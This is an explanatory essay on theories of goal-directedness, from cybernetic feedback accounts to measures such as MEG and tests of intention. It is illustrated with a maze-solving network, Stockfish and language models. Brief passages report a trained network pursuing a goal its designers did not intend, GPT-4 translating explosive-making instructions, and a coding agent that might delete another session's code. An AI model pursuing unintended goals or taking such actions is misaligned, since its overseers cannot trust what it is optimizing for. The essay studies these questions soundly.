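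The dog that goes round by the gap in the fence has both persistence and plasticity. The thermostat is persistent, but its plasticity is limited because it can only turn on the heating, whether the room starts at 16 degrees or 19.

These definitions mention neither wanting nor designers. If a lightning strike assembled a working thermostat, it would still be plastic and persistent. A designer's wishes don't determine the goal either. Tugby cites a remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener that a weapon could direct itself at innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended. In the maze program, the mouse got to the corner through mazes it had never met, so on this account the corner is its goal, whatever its makers wanted. The behavioural account is plainly better on this point than Aquinas's picture of the archer and the arrow, which didn't allow for a target that nobody gave.

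### The empty mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler used the case of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole to raise two difficulties for this view. One is that if purpose is behaviour controlled by signals from the goal, the cat has no purpose, because an absent mouse sends no signals. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) gives the similar case of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up.

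The other difficulty is that the crouching fits too many goals. The cat could be waiting for a mouse, a bird or anything small that moves, and an observer who has never seen it catch something can't tell which. The observer can't tell from how the behaviour ends either, since nothing comes out of the hole. Appealing to what the cat intends would defeat the theory's aim, which was to explain purpose without relying on intentions.

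The usual reply is that the cat is waiting for a mouse if it would have chased one that came out. But it would probably have chased a bird as well, so this test doesn't settle which of the two is its goal. The test can also give the wrong answer. If the cat's owner were ready to grab it at the first squeak, the cat would not have chased the mouse, although it is certainly waiting for one. A defender can add "provided that nothing interferes", but the cat would also behave differently if it smelled fish, and it is hard to say whether the fish interferes without asking whether it keeps the cat from its goal. Tugby argues that the obvious versions of the reply either face counterexamples like these or become empty.

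He suggests that philosophers might stop trying to reduce goal-directedness to patterns of behaviour and accept it as a real property of certain complex systems, perhaps a kind of disposition. A cat could then be directed at mice without ever meeting one, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. This solves the problem of the empty hole, but the theory no longer explains purpose in terms of something else, which was what made it attractive.

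The maze experiments show that testing can narrow down the mouse's possible goals without identifying a single one. Moving the cheese out of the corner showed what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere, and the result counted heavily against the cheese as its goal. But it did not show whether the mouse was heading for the corner itself or for wherever the upward and rightward passages led. Another experiment could distinguish those two goals, but it would leave some other pair undistinguished.

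### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) takes up the approach again but drops the requirement of feedback. It starts from the *configuration space*, all the arrangements a physical system could be in. An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in a large region of that space, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target set*, despite *perturbations*, or interference along the way. Flint's fullest example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint.

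| | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Maze program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration space | The ball's positions and speeds, together with the bowl | States of the room, the sensor and the boiler | States of the maze, the mouse and the computer |
| Target set | The ball at rest at the bottom | The sensor between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees | The mouse in the top right corner |
| Basin of attraction | The ball anywhere inside the rim | Any temperature from which the room can get back to 20 | Any maze and starting square from which the mouse gets to the corner |
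| A perturbation it survives | A push | A window open for a few minutes | Someone moving the cheese |
| A perturbation it doesn't survive | A barrier across the slope | A cut wire | Scrambled parameters |

Training the maze program was a separate optimizing system. Its configuration space also included the network's parameters, and its target set contained settings that earned high reward. The two systems can have different targets, so a training procedure that moved towards more cheese could produce a mouse that moves towards a corner.

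Flint also asks how easily one can change a system's target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing where the ball settles requires reshaping the bowl, while changing the thermostat's target only requires turning the dial. If a robot is pushing the ball to the bottom, changing a few cells of its memory could make it push the ball to the top just as persistently. Persistence and plasticity don't capture this *retargetability*, which suggests that one small part of the system determines the target of the whole.

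He treats optimization as a matter of degree, and so does a reply in the forum exchange *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*. The reply compares AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with a language model trained only to predict text. AlphaGo steers towards a win whatever its opponent does, but the language model does something else entirely when given a different prompt.

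### Marbles, caps and funnels

Nagel thought that a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl should not count as goal-directed, though it gets there from any side and returns after a push. He therefore adopted a further condition from Sommerhoff, called *orthogonality*, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the response must be able to vary independently. This separates a thermostat from the marble, because someone could disconnect the boiler, leaving the room cold and the heating off, whereas the force on the marble follows directly from its position on the slope. It is less clear why the condition should matter to having a goal, since a thermostat that nobody could disconnect would regulate the room just as well.

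Flint counts the ball as a weak optimizing system but wants to exclude the bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had used as a counterexample to earlier definitions. A cap keeps the water within a small set of places, but Flint argues that this isn't optimization because the water starts in that set and merely stays there. If someone spills a drop on the table, it doesn't return to the bottle.

This excludes the cap but not a funnel. Water that lands anywhere inside the rim runs down into the bottle, and runs down again if someone splashes it up the side. The funnel has a wide basin, a small target set and some resistance to interference, but nobody thinks it is pursuing a goal.

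A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* objects that Flint's definition describes what mathematicians already call an attractor, and that it would count infectious bacteria and global warming as optimizers. The reviewer would also require an agent to learn, so that it can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. This requirement excludes the funnel and the thermostat. The maze program is harder to classify, because its network handles unfamiliar mazes but learns nothing after training.

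Flint might reply that he never offered an account of purpose. He sets aside whether optimization requires intentions, and he distinguishes optimizing systems from the narrower class of goal-directed agents. A tree is an optimizing system because it grows back even after being cut off at the base, but it is not a goal-directed agent because no part of it directs the rest. Anyone who wants to use his definition as an account of ends has to argue separately that optimizing systems have ends.

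### Who draws the space

Whether a system converges on a target depends on which of its properties one tracks. A ball released high in a bowl and one released low both come to rest at the bottom, so their positions converge. But the higher ball loses more energy to friction, and so leaves itself and the bowl slightly warmer than the lower one does. Someone who tracked every molecule would find that different starts led to different finishes, with no convergence.

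Flint insists on analysing whole physical systems, down to the atoms of the computer that runs a program, but he defines the target by a few features he chooses, such as the number in a memory cell. His satellite example shows that this choice can determine whether a system counts as optimizing. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit, but later lists it as an example of a system that loops through its target states.

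A defender can say that depending on an observer's choice is no more of a problem here than it is for motion. Whether a passenger is moving depends on whether one measures against the train or the ground, but once someone has chosen, the question has a factual answer. Similarly, once an observer has decided to track the ball's position, it is a fact that the ball converges. That seems good enough for a measure of optimization, but it is less satisfactory as an account of ends, because what the cellist is trying to do doesn't seem to depend on which of her features her neighbour decides to track.

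### Whether goal attributions state facts

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that the goal of a salmon's journey is to reach its home stream, and Nagel counted a tadpole's development into a frog as goal-directed. Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true, which Nagel and his opponents mostly took for granted, and gives reasons for doubt. Outside neuroscience and psychology, biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed". The explanation of how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend, from an early age, to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps, as the *projectivist* view holds, people read goals into nature, and these processes have in common only that each looks to people as if something were consciously aiming at a goal.

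The variety of mechanisms is not strong evidence by itself. Beetles and helicopters both fly, though by very different means. Similarly, the salmon gets back on course after a detour, whatever explains it. The projectivist's better point is that calling the stream its goal goes further, since this picks out one of the many outcomes that fit the same swimming.

Okasha thinks that behaviour alone can't justify picking one, and that the best hope is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. His example is the *Portia* spider, which detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and appears to survey the route beforehand. Experiments suggest that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. On the behavioural account the rule makes no difference, because the spider still reaches its prey by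 whatever way is open. But if planning requires a representation of the prey at the end of the route, a spider following this rule is not planning.

He thinks some talk of animals' goals is more than projection. People's actions often come from representations of what they want, and he sees no reason to deny the same of some other animals, given their shared ancestry and similar nervous systems. He also defends a looser use of "goal" in evolutionary biology, where it can be useful to treat an organism as an agent trying to reproduce, provided that its traits work together towards that goal. This condition fails in an ant infected with a liver fluke, which makes the ant climb a blade of grass each evening and cling to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Asking what the ant is trying to achieve would not help a biologist understand this behaviour.

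### Setting the dial

The 1943 paper mentions choice only once, where Rosenblueth and colleagues write that in a voluntary action "what we select voluntarily is a specific purpose, not a specific movement". Someone who decides to drink selects that purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically. Choosing an end would then be like setting a thermostat, after which a feedback loop controls the temperature.

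The behavioural account doesn't explain how anyone selects a purpose, but a defender could appeal to another feedback loop. A device might aim to keep the monthly heating bill at 100 pounds by lowering the thermostat by a degree whenever the bill runs over. It would then be setting the thermostat's target in order to meet its own. The cellist's decision to learn an instrument might likewise result from a wider process that steers her towards a satisfying life. Something still has to set the highest target. Aquinas faced the same regress and ended it at happiness, which nobody chooses, so having an unchosen highest target is not a problem peculiar to the behavioural account.

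The view has a harder time explaining how people give up an end. Okasha observes that people often pursue something briefly and then drop it, which makes them less persistent than many simpler systems. If persistence is the measure, the cellist who could be talked out of her lessons is less directed at playing the cello than a thermostat is at 20 degrees. A defender can look for persistence in a higher-level target that she was still steering towards when she stopped. But if she quits because she becomes convinced that playing isn't worth her Tuesday evenings, the defender has to find a further target that quitting served, and the only evidence for that target may be that she quit.

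## The view that a system has a goal when a goal best explains it

The cellist's decision to give up her lessons is easy to understand if she cares about her father and believes he dreads Tuesday evenings alone, but hard to explain if having an end means persisting with it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on explanations that appeal to what someone cares about and believes. In his view, a system has a goal if crediting it with that goal, together with suitable beliefs, is a good way to predict what it does.

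### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) explains the three *stances*, or strategies for predicting a system, that Dennett distinguished. Someone playing against a chess computer could take the *physical stance* and work out its next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. This is possible in principle for any system, but nobody could do it during a game. She could take the *design stance* and assume that the computer will do what its makers designed it to do. She would then expect a legal move, and probably a good one, but wouldn't know which. Or she could take the *intentional stance* and treat the computer as if it had beliefs and desires and would act rationally on them. If she leaves a rook undefended where the computer's bishop can take it, she can predict that the bishop will do so, because she assumes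 that the computer wants to win and knows the rook is there.

To use the intentional stance, one ascribes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. One then asks what it would be rational for the system to do. In Frankish's example, one would expect a dehydrated animal within sight of water to go and drink, but to stay away if it also believes that a predator is waiting there. One cannot predict what the animal will do from its desire to drink alone, so interpreters have to ascribe beliefs and desires together.

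Dennett held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. On his view, the beliefs and desires need not correspond to separate parts of the machinery. Frankish calls theories of this kind *shallow*, in contrast to *deep* theories, which identify beliefs and desires with inner states that cause behaviour.

Dennett called his position *mild realism* because he thought interpreters pick out patterns that are really there in what a system does. He rejected the idea that goals exist only in the mind of whoever is making the predictions. For example, two chess computers with different chips and programs may both capture undefended rooks and exchange pieces when they are ahead. Records of the electrical events in each would be enormously long and have little in common. "It wants to win" is a short description that fits both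 computers, and it also applies to games that neither has played. Someone who uses it to predict most of the next thousand moves correctly has learned something about the computers.

Dennett also saw no principled way to separate systems that really have desires from systems that people merely find it convenient to treat as if they do. He was therefore willing to count a thermostat as a very simple intentional system. But he held that one should take the intentional stance only when it gives predictive power that the other stances can't feasibly give, and that one should not ascribe more detailed beliefs than the predictions require. A thermostat can't distinguish a room from a tank of water, so the most one can say is that it believes the something is too something, not that the room is too hot.

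The word "feasibly" is a problem because what is feasible depends on who is predicting. An engineer with a second copy of the chess program could find out each move by running the copy, without considering what the program wants. It would be strange if the program stopped wanting to win because she could do this. Dennett could answer that the pattern is there even for someone who doesn't need it, but then he couldn't deny that the funnel wants the water to go into the bottle just because physics predicts it easily. A better rule would be that a system has a goal if describing it in terms of goals is much simpler than any other description that predicts as well, whoever is predicting. This excludes the funnel, since "water runs downhill" is at least as simple.

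### What chatbots want

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies *interpretationism*, a general form of this view, to language models. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't have to be conscious or intelligent, and no particular part of it has to correspond to a given desire.

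Lederman and Mahowald compare this with *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, and want nothing. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did. They argue that even new sentences can get their meaning from people in this way. Their example is a program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare's birth and replaces his name with Plato's. The resulting sentence is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because its words and grammar come from human writing.

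New names are a harder case. Suppose a user asks a model to invent a board game, and it names one of the pieces a "tolwick" and uses the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. Nobody had used the word for that piece before, so the model can't have copied the reference from anyone. If the model intended "tolwick" to refer to the piece, that would explain how the word came to refer to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The strength of that evidence depends on how well other explanations predict the same behavior. Human authors who introduce a name usually keep using it for the same thing, so someone who thinks the model merely continues texts the way people do would also expect it to use "tolwick" consistently.

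Frankish tried out the intentional stance by asking ChatGPT about the novelist Balzac. It told him that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, and when asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no. From the design stance, one can predict only that the model will give some appropriate reply, and one could predict that much even for a model trained on a language one can't read. To predict that the reply will be "no", one has to treat the question as meaningful and the model as having a belief about where the wedding took place.

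It is less clear what the model wanted. Frankish describes a dilemma in which it is implausible that chatbots have desires to communicate and also implausible that they lack them. A person who answered his questions would probably want him to know where Balzac married. But a chatbot that gives the right answer will usually also write a confident paragraph setting the wedding in Rome if a user asks for one. A desire to produce whatever the conversation calls for predicts both replies, while a desire to inform people predicts only the first. Frankish concludes that, even on a generous interpretation, chatbots have a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. In that respect they would resemble the chess computer, whose moves all serve a single desire.

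For interpretationists, a desire has to explain a model's behavior as well as its statements, so its stated preferences aren't enough to establish what it wants. In the experiments in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the quality of models' work changed when the prompt urged effort, but not when they could bring about outcomes that matched their stated preferences.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Dennett gave no measure of how well a goal has to predict behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) supplies one, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It compares predicting a system's choices on the assumption that the system is optimizing a particular *utility function* (an objective function over outcomes) with guessing them at random.

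MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right. They represent this as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The position of the cheese, S, influences the mouse's decision, D, and S and D determine T, whether the mouse gets the cheese. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

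The next step is to say how a mouse with this goal would behave. A perfect mouse would always go to the cheese, but a creature can also pursue a goal badly, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of skill. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they take the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. *Entropy* is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming habits that the goal gives no reason to expect. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

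π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / [ sum over every option d′ of exp(β · U(d′, s)) ]

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of option d when the cheese is at s. The number β is called the rationality parameter. When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, when β is large it nearly always makes the best move, and when β is negative it favours the worst one.

The score for a mouse with policy π is then

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

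where n is the number of options and E_π is the average over what the mouse actually does. With several decisions, one adds up the terms for each of them.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best value of β is then about 1.10, at which the model gives that move a probability of 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the model scores log 0.9, or −0.15, on nine runs out of ten and log 0.1, or −3.32, on the other, for an average of −0.47. Random guessing gives each move a probability of one half, so it scores −1 every time. The difference is 0.53 bits.

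| Runs in which the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |
| 0% | −∞ | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so in their paper the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 and the perfect mouse scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues note that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always reaches it. They intend the score to reflect how unlikely it is that the mouse's results, good or bad, are an accident. They mention that one could give avoidance a negative score by checking whether the mouse does better or worse than chance, but they leave this out for simplicity. Identifying the mouse's goal requires that check, because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese may well have the goal of avoiding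 it.

Doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them does not change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. But the maximum score depends on how many decisions there are and how many options each one offers. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices can score up to 10 bits. The score therefore measures how much evidence the behaviour provides, so a higher score for a chess program than for the mouse would not show that the program was more devoted to winning than the mouse was to cheese.

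### Easy goals, and means that look like ends

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent must cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They computed the optimal policy for goals one, two, three and four squares long. The policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively, each measured against the reward it was optimal for. Every policy was optimal, but the larger goals were easier to reach, so reaching them was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at them.

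When they searched instead for the utility function that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the designers' reward did. Scoring goals this way is sensible for detecting them, but it works less well as an account of what having a goal is, because some people have ends they could hardly fail to achieve. A man who lives in the middle of a desert and wants never to go near the sea gets what he wants almost whatever he does. His score for that goal would be close to zero, even if he had moved there to avoid the sea.

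The measure also has difficulty distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. Suppose the cellist's practice brings her closer to playing the Bach suites only by improving her intonation. Her score for good intonation will then be at least as high as her score for playing the suites. They see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a distant goal without waiting for the distant future. But a high score for intonation therefore doesn't show that intonation is what she ultimately cares about.

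The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If utility functions can be defined over a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in a given situation gets the maximum score, which is as uninteresting as the brick's objective. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring behaviour against its effects, and they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. An observer can also miss a goal by leaving out what the system is pursuing, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than as evidence that there is none.

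### Changing what actions do

The cellist's neighbour could predict her Tuesday evenings perfectly from her timetable, without knowing anything about what she wants. His predictions would go wrong only if something changed, for example if her teacher became so bad that the lessons no longer improved her playing. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent by its response to such changes, roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

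A thermostat fails this test in at least one respect. If an electrician crosses its wires so that switching the heating on cools the room, it still switches the heating on when the room is cold. The householder passes, because she notices the cold and calls the electrician back. The maze program is harder to classify. If the researchers reversed the controls after training, so that "up" moved the mouse down, the network could not learn the new controls, because its parameters no longer change. But if they put a new wall in the maze, which also changes what a move does, it would probably find a way round. Whether the network counts as an agent therefore depends on which changes we consider.

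MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on "Discovering Agents", make a similar criticism of that paper's method. The method requires someone to label certain variables as *mechanisms*, which set how the other variables behave, but it does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. They show that one can draw the example of the mouse and the cheese with or without mechanisms, and that the method finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms. The method also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG allows for degrees. However, MEG covers only the situations in which someone has measured the system. In the training mazes, "get to the cheese" and "get to the corner" predict the same moves, so they receive the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under deliberate changes might separate real goals from ones that happen to fit.

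### Missing cheese, black holes and two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments are variations on the mouse-and-cheese example.

In one example, the grid contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, since it would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. However, MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score in such cases is always zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof but reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but it is a weak objection if the score measures evidence, because no behaviour in such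 a grid is evidence of a desire to get cheese.

The example does show a different weakness, which is that a hungry mouse searching an empty grid square by square scores zero for wanting cheese, although it is surely looking for some. The cat at the empty mousehole raises the same problem. Averaging over many grids, some of which contain cheese, would give the mouse a good score, but the observer would have to decide which grids are relevant.

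In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one models the situation, since its choices may lead it through different states that all have the same utility. But the proof requires only that every policy earns the same utility. If falling into the black hole is all that counts, the score is therefore zero, however many states one distinguishes on the way. The score can rise above zero only if the observer changes the candidate goal, for instance to falling in as soon as possible.

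Their argument about the *granularity* of goals is stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece or any piece. It might want to eat the cheese now, to claim it and eat it later, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities, for example by swapping cheddar for cream cheese, but as with the maze mouse they always leave others. Dennett's rule of parsimony, under which the interpreter leaves out any detail that doesn't improve the predictions, gives a partial answer. The mouse then wants something like cheese, and there may be no fact about whether it wants cheese as such or fatty yellow food. This is easier to accept about a mouse than about the cellist, who seems to know whether she wants to play the Bach suites or only to impress her friends. An interpretationist can count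 her answers to questions as part of her behaviour, but people are sometimes wrong about why they do things, so her answers have to fit with the rest of what she does.

In the last variation, two mice smell the same cheese and decide where to go at the same moment, each taking the other's decision into account. The arrows in the diagram now form a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' method doesn't allow. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer may depend on what the other expects it to think. Methods from game theory can deal with such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for measuring goals among people or groups of AI systems, but it doesn't show that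 the mice have no goals, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't claim that it does.

They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. MacDermott and colleagues could accept this, since they define the score relative to a candidate utility function. A score can be relative and still be objective, just as whether a key fits a lock depends on both but isn't a matter of opinion. But MacDermott and colleagues would then give up the idea that the score identifies *the* goal of a system, because a system may score highly for several utility functions, and a high score for one does not show which of them the system was designed to pursue.

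Rajcic and Søgaard recommend running AI systems in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. This may well be a good way to find dangerous behaviour. But persistence is always toward some outcome, so whoever records it still has to choose which outcomes to look for.

### Whether it is only a matter of words

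Yudkowsky and Soares let readers decide whether to say that Stockfish "wants" to win, because they think their argument doesn't depend on the word. In the online *Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use "wants" to mean that an AI behaves as though it wants things, steering reliably towards certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change, not that it has human-style feelings. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, quotes their description of this behaviour in Stockfish, which defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits its opponent's mistakes. People who agree that Stockfish does all this will expect the same moves from it whether or not they call it wanting.

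In The Hinternet, Justin Smith-Ruiu calls this a retreat. He says that AI "enthusiasts" began by predicting that machines would develop malign intentions, and now insist that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions at all. In his view, much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if machines will become conscious. He also thinks it matters for prediction whether a machine is something that, in Descartes's words, "doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, refuses".

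The charge of retreating seems too quick, since a player can expect Stockfish to trap her queen without thinking it is conscious. But Smith-Ruiu is right that saying a system "wants" something can imply further predictions. A person who badly wants to win a chess match might study her opponent's old games, complain about the lighting or, if she was unscrupulous, cheat with a hidden phone. Stockfish only chooses moves. "It wants to win" and "it chooses moves that tend to lead to checkmate" lead us to expect the same moves but different behaviour away from the board, so the difference between them is more than verbal. On the evidence, the second description fits Stockfish better. The first might fit a more general system that played equally well.

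None of this shows that consciousness makes a difference to prediction. To show that, Smith-Ruiu would need a reason to expect a conscious machine to act differently from an unconscious one that had behaved the same way until now. An interpretationist could accept such a reason, and would treat the difference in behaviour as a difference in what the two machines want. But she can't accept that two machines might behave alike in every possible situation and still want different things. Suppose one chess program finds its moves by searching ahead, and another looks up each position in an impossibly large table copied from the first program's games. They play the same move in every position, so if one wants to win, the interpretationist has to say the other does too.

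## The view that goals are inner states with the right role and history

Someone who denies that both chess programs want to win has to find an internal difference between them. The program that searches ahead has states that represent future positions, and it chooses moves based on how it scores the positions that follow. The lookup table only pairs positions with moves. Philosophers who rely on this kind of difference hold that a goal is an inner state that helps produce a system's behavior because of what the state represents. Some add that the state must have the right history, usually one of learning.

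### Reasons as causes

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people's reasons for acting cause their actions. Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that, on this account, a person's primary reason is a belief together with a *pro-attitude*, such as a desire, and that the pair both makes sense of the action and causes it. The cellist rents an instrument because she wants to learn and believes she can't practise without one.

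Causation matters because people can have reasons that they don't act on. Suppose the cellist's teacher is also an old friend. Her wish to see him and her wish to play well would each make sense of her going to the lesson, but she might be going only to improve her playing. On Davidson's account, the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to go.

Davidson saw that a movement isn't done for a purpose just because a matching desire and belief caused it. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire and belief caused the movement they would justify, but he didn't let go in order to be rid of the weight. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, and Davidson gave up hope of stating in general what the right kind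 of causation is. The same problem can arise with machines. If a robot's planning computations overheat its arm, and the arm drops a parcel exactly where the robot had planned to put it, the robot has not delivered the parcel on purpose.

A natural repair is to require that the inner state guide the movement. A climber who let go deliberately would shake his hand free if the rope caught on his glove. This brings back the feedback of the 1943 account, but now a representation guides the movement, not the goal itself. This also explains the cat at the empty mousehole, since a state that represents a mouse can keep the cat crouching when there is no mouse.

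### Intended and foreseen effects

An action has many effects, and the agent does it for the sake of only some of them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for which ones. An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good for the agent. In symbols,

E_π[ U ] ≤ E_π̂[ U, with Y fixed at the value it takes under π ]

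where π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ is an alternative, U is the agent's total utility and Y is the outcome in question.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the payment at 100 and the fire at −30, and doesn't care about the car.

| What Bob does | Guarantee | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
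| Burns the garage | None | 70 |
| Leaves it alone | None | 0 |
| Leaves it alone | The insurer pays | 100 |
| Leaves it alone | Alice's car burns | 0 |

Bob intended to get the payment, because if it came anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone. He only foresaw the loss of the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car burned anyway. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also be worth 100, so Ward and colleagues require that Y contain nothing superfluous. Otherwise the car's loss would count as intended because it came along with the payment. They still allow several outcomes to count together when no single one would be enough, as when someone gives to charity partly to help, to impress her friends and to get the tax deduction.

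Ward and colleagues also discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They explain that Louis didn't intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But if he had recognised his uncle and lost control from the shock, his beliefs would have been correct and the killing still would not have been intentional. Ward and colleagues could answer that their definition covers only decisions, and losing control isn't one. That seems right, but it assumes the distinction between decisions and other behaviour, which deviant chains make hard to draw.

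The definition refers to the agent's beliefs about causes, which are hard to determine in a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system changes its policy. The two versions agree for a system that makes the best choice under every such intervention and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. When a user told GPT-4, a language model, that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical help.

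Another of their trials shows how easily the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how. They suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted it to what the instructions were for, or changed how it balanced helpfulness against harm. One could check this by adding a sentence that names the explosive without claiming to know how to make it. The behavioural version of the test also applies very broadly, as they acknowledge. If someone holds a thermostat's sensor at 20 degrees, the heating stays off, so the thermostat passes too. Nor can the behavioural version distinguish the two chess programs, since they respond alike to everything. That requires the version that refers to the agent's own model of causes.

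### Intention as commitment

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. Someone may want to learn the cello and also want to keep her Tuesdays free. Once she intends to learn, she treats the question as settled unless she has a new reason to reopen it, and she starts to think about how to find a teacher. Her intention also has to fit her other plans, so she can't book a lesson for an evening when she intends to be in another city.

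The maze network shows few of these marks. It computes each move afresh from the screen, so only the mouse's new position carries over from one move to the next. It keeps heading for the corner by repeating a similar calculation, not by treating the destination as already decided. Its moves are means to reaching the corner in that they lead there, but this doesn't show that it first settled on the corner and then looked for a route. It has no other plans that this one could conflict with.

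A language model that can use tools does better. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break an objective into smaller ones, write a plan, follow it, and try something else when it fails. The plan stays in the text the model reads at each later step, so it can determine what the model does next, and it clearly prompts reasoning about means. To check that the plan guides the work, one could alter a line and see whether the later steps change.

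Resistance to reconsideration is less certain, since Goldstein and Levinstein also report that small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly change what language models do. An agent's plans usually fit together only within one session. They point out that each session starts without memory of the others, so an agent might delete a function that another session's plan relies on. Developers can reduce this problem by letting agents keep notes between sessions.

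A system that fails these tests may still have goals. A dog can want its bone without planning for next week, and Bratman regarded planners as a special kind of purposeful agent.

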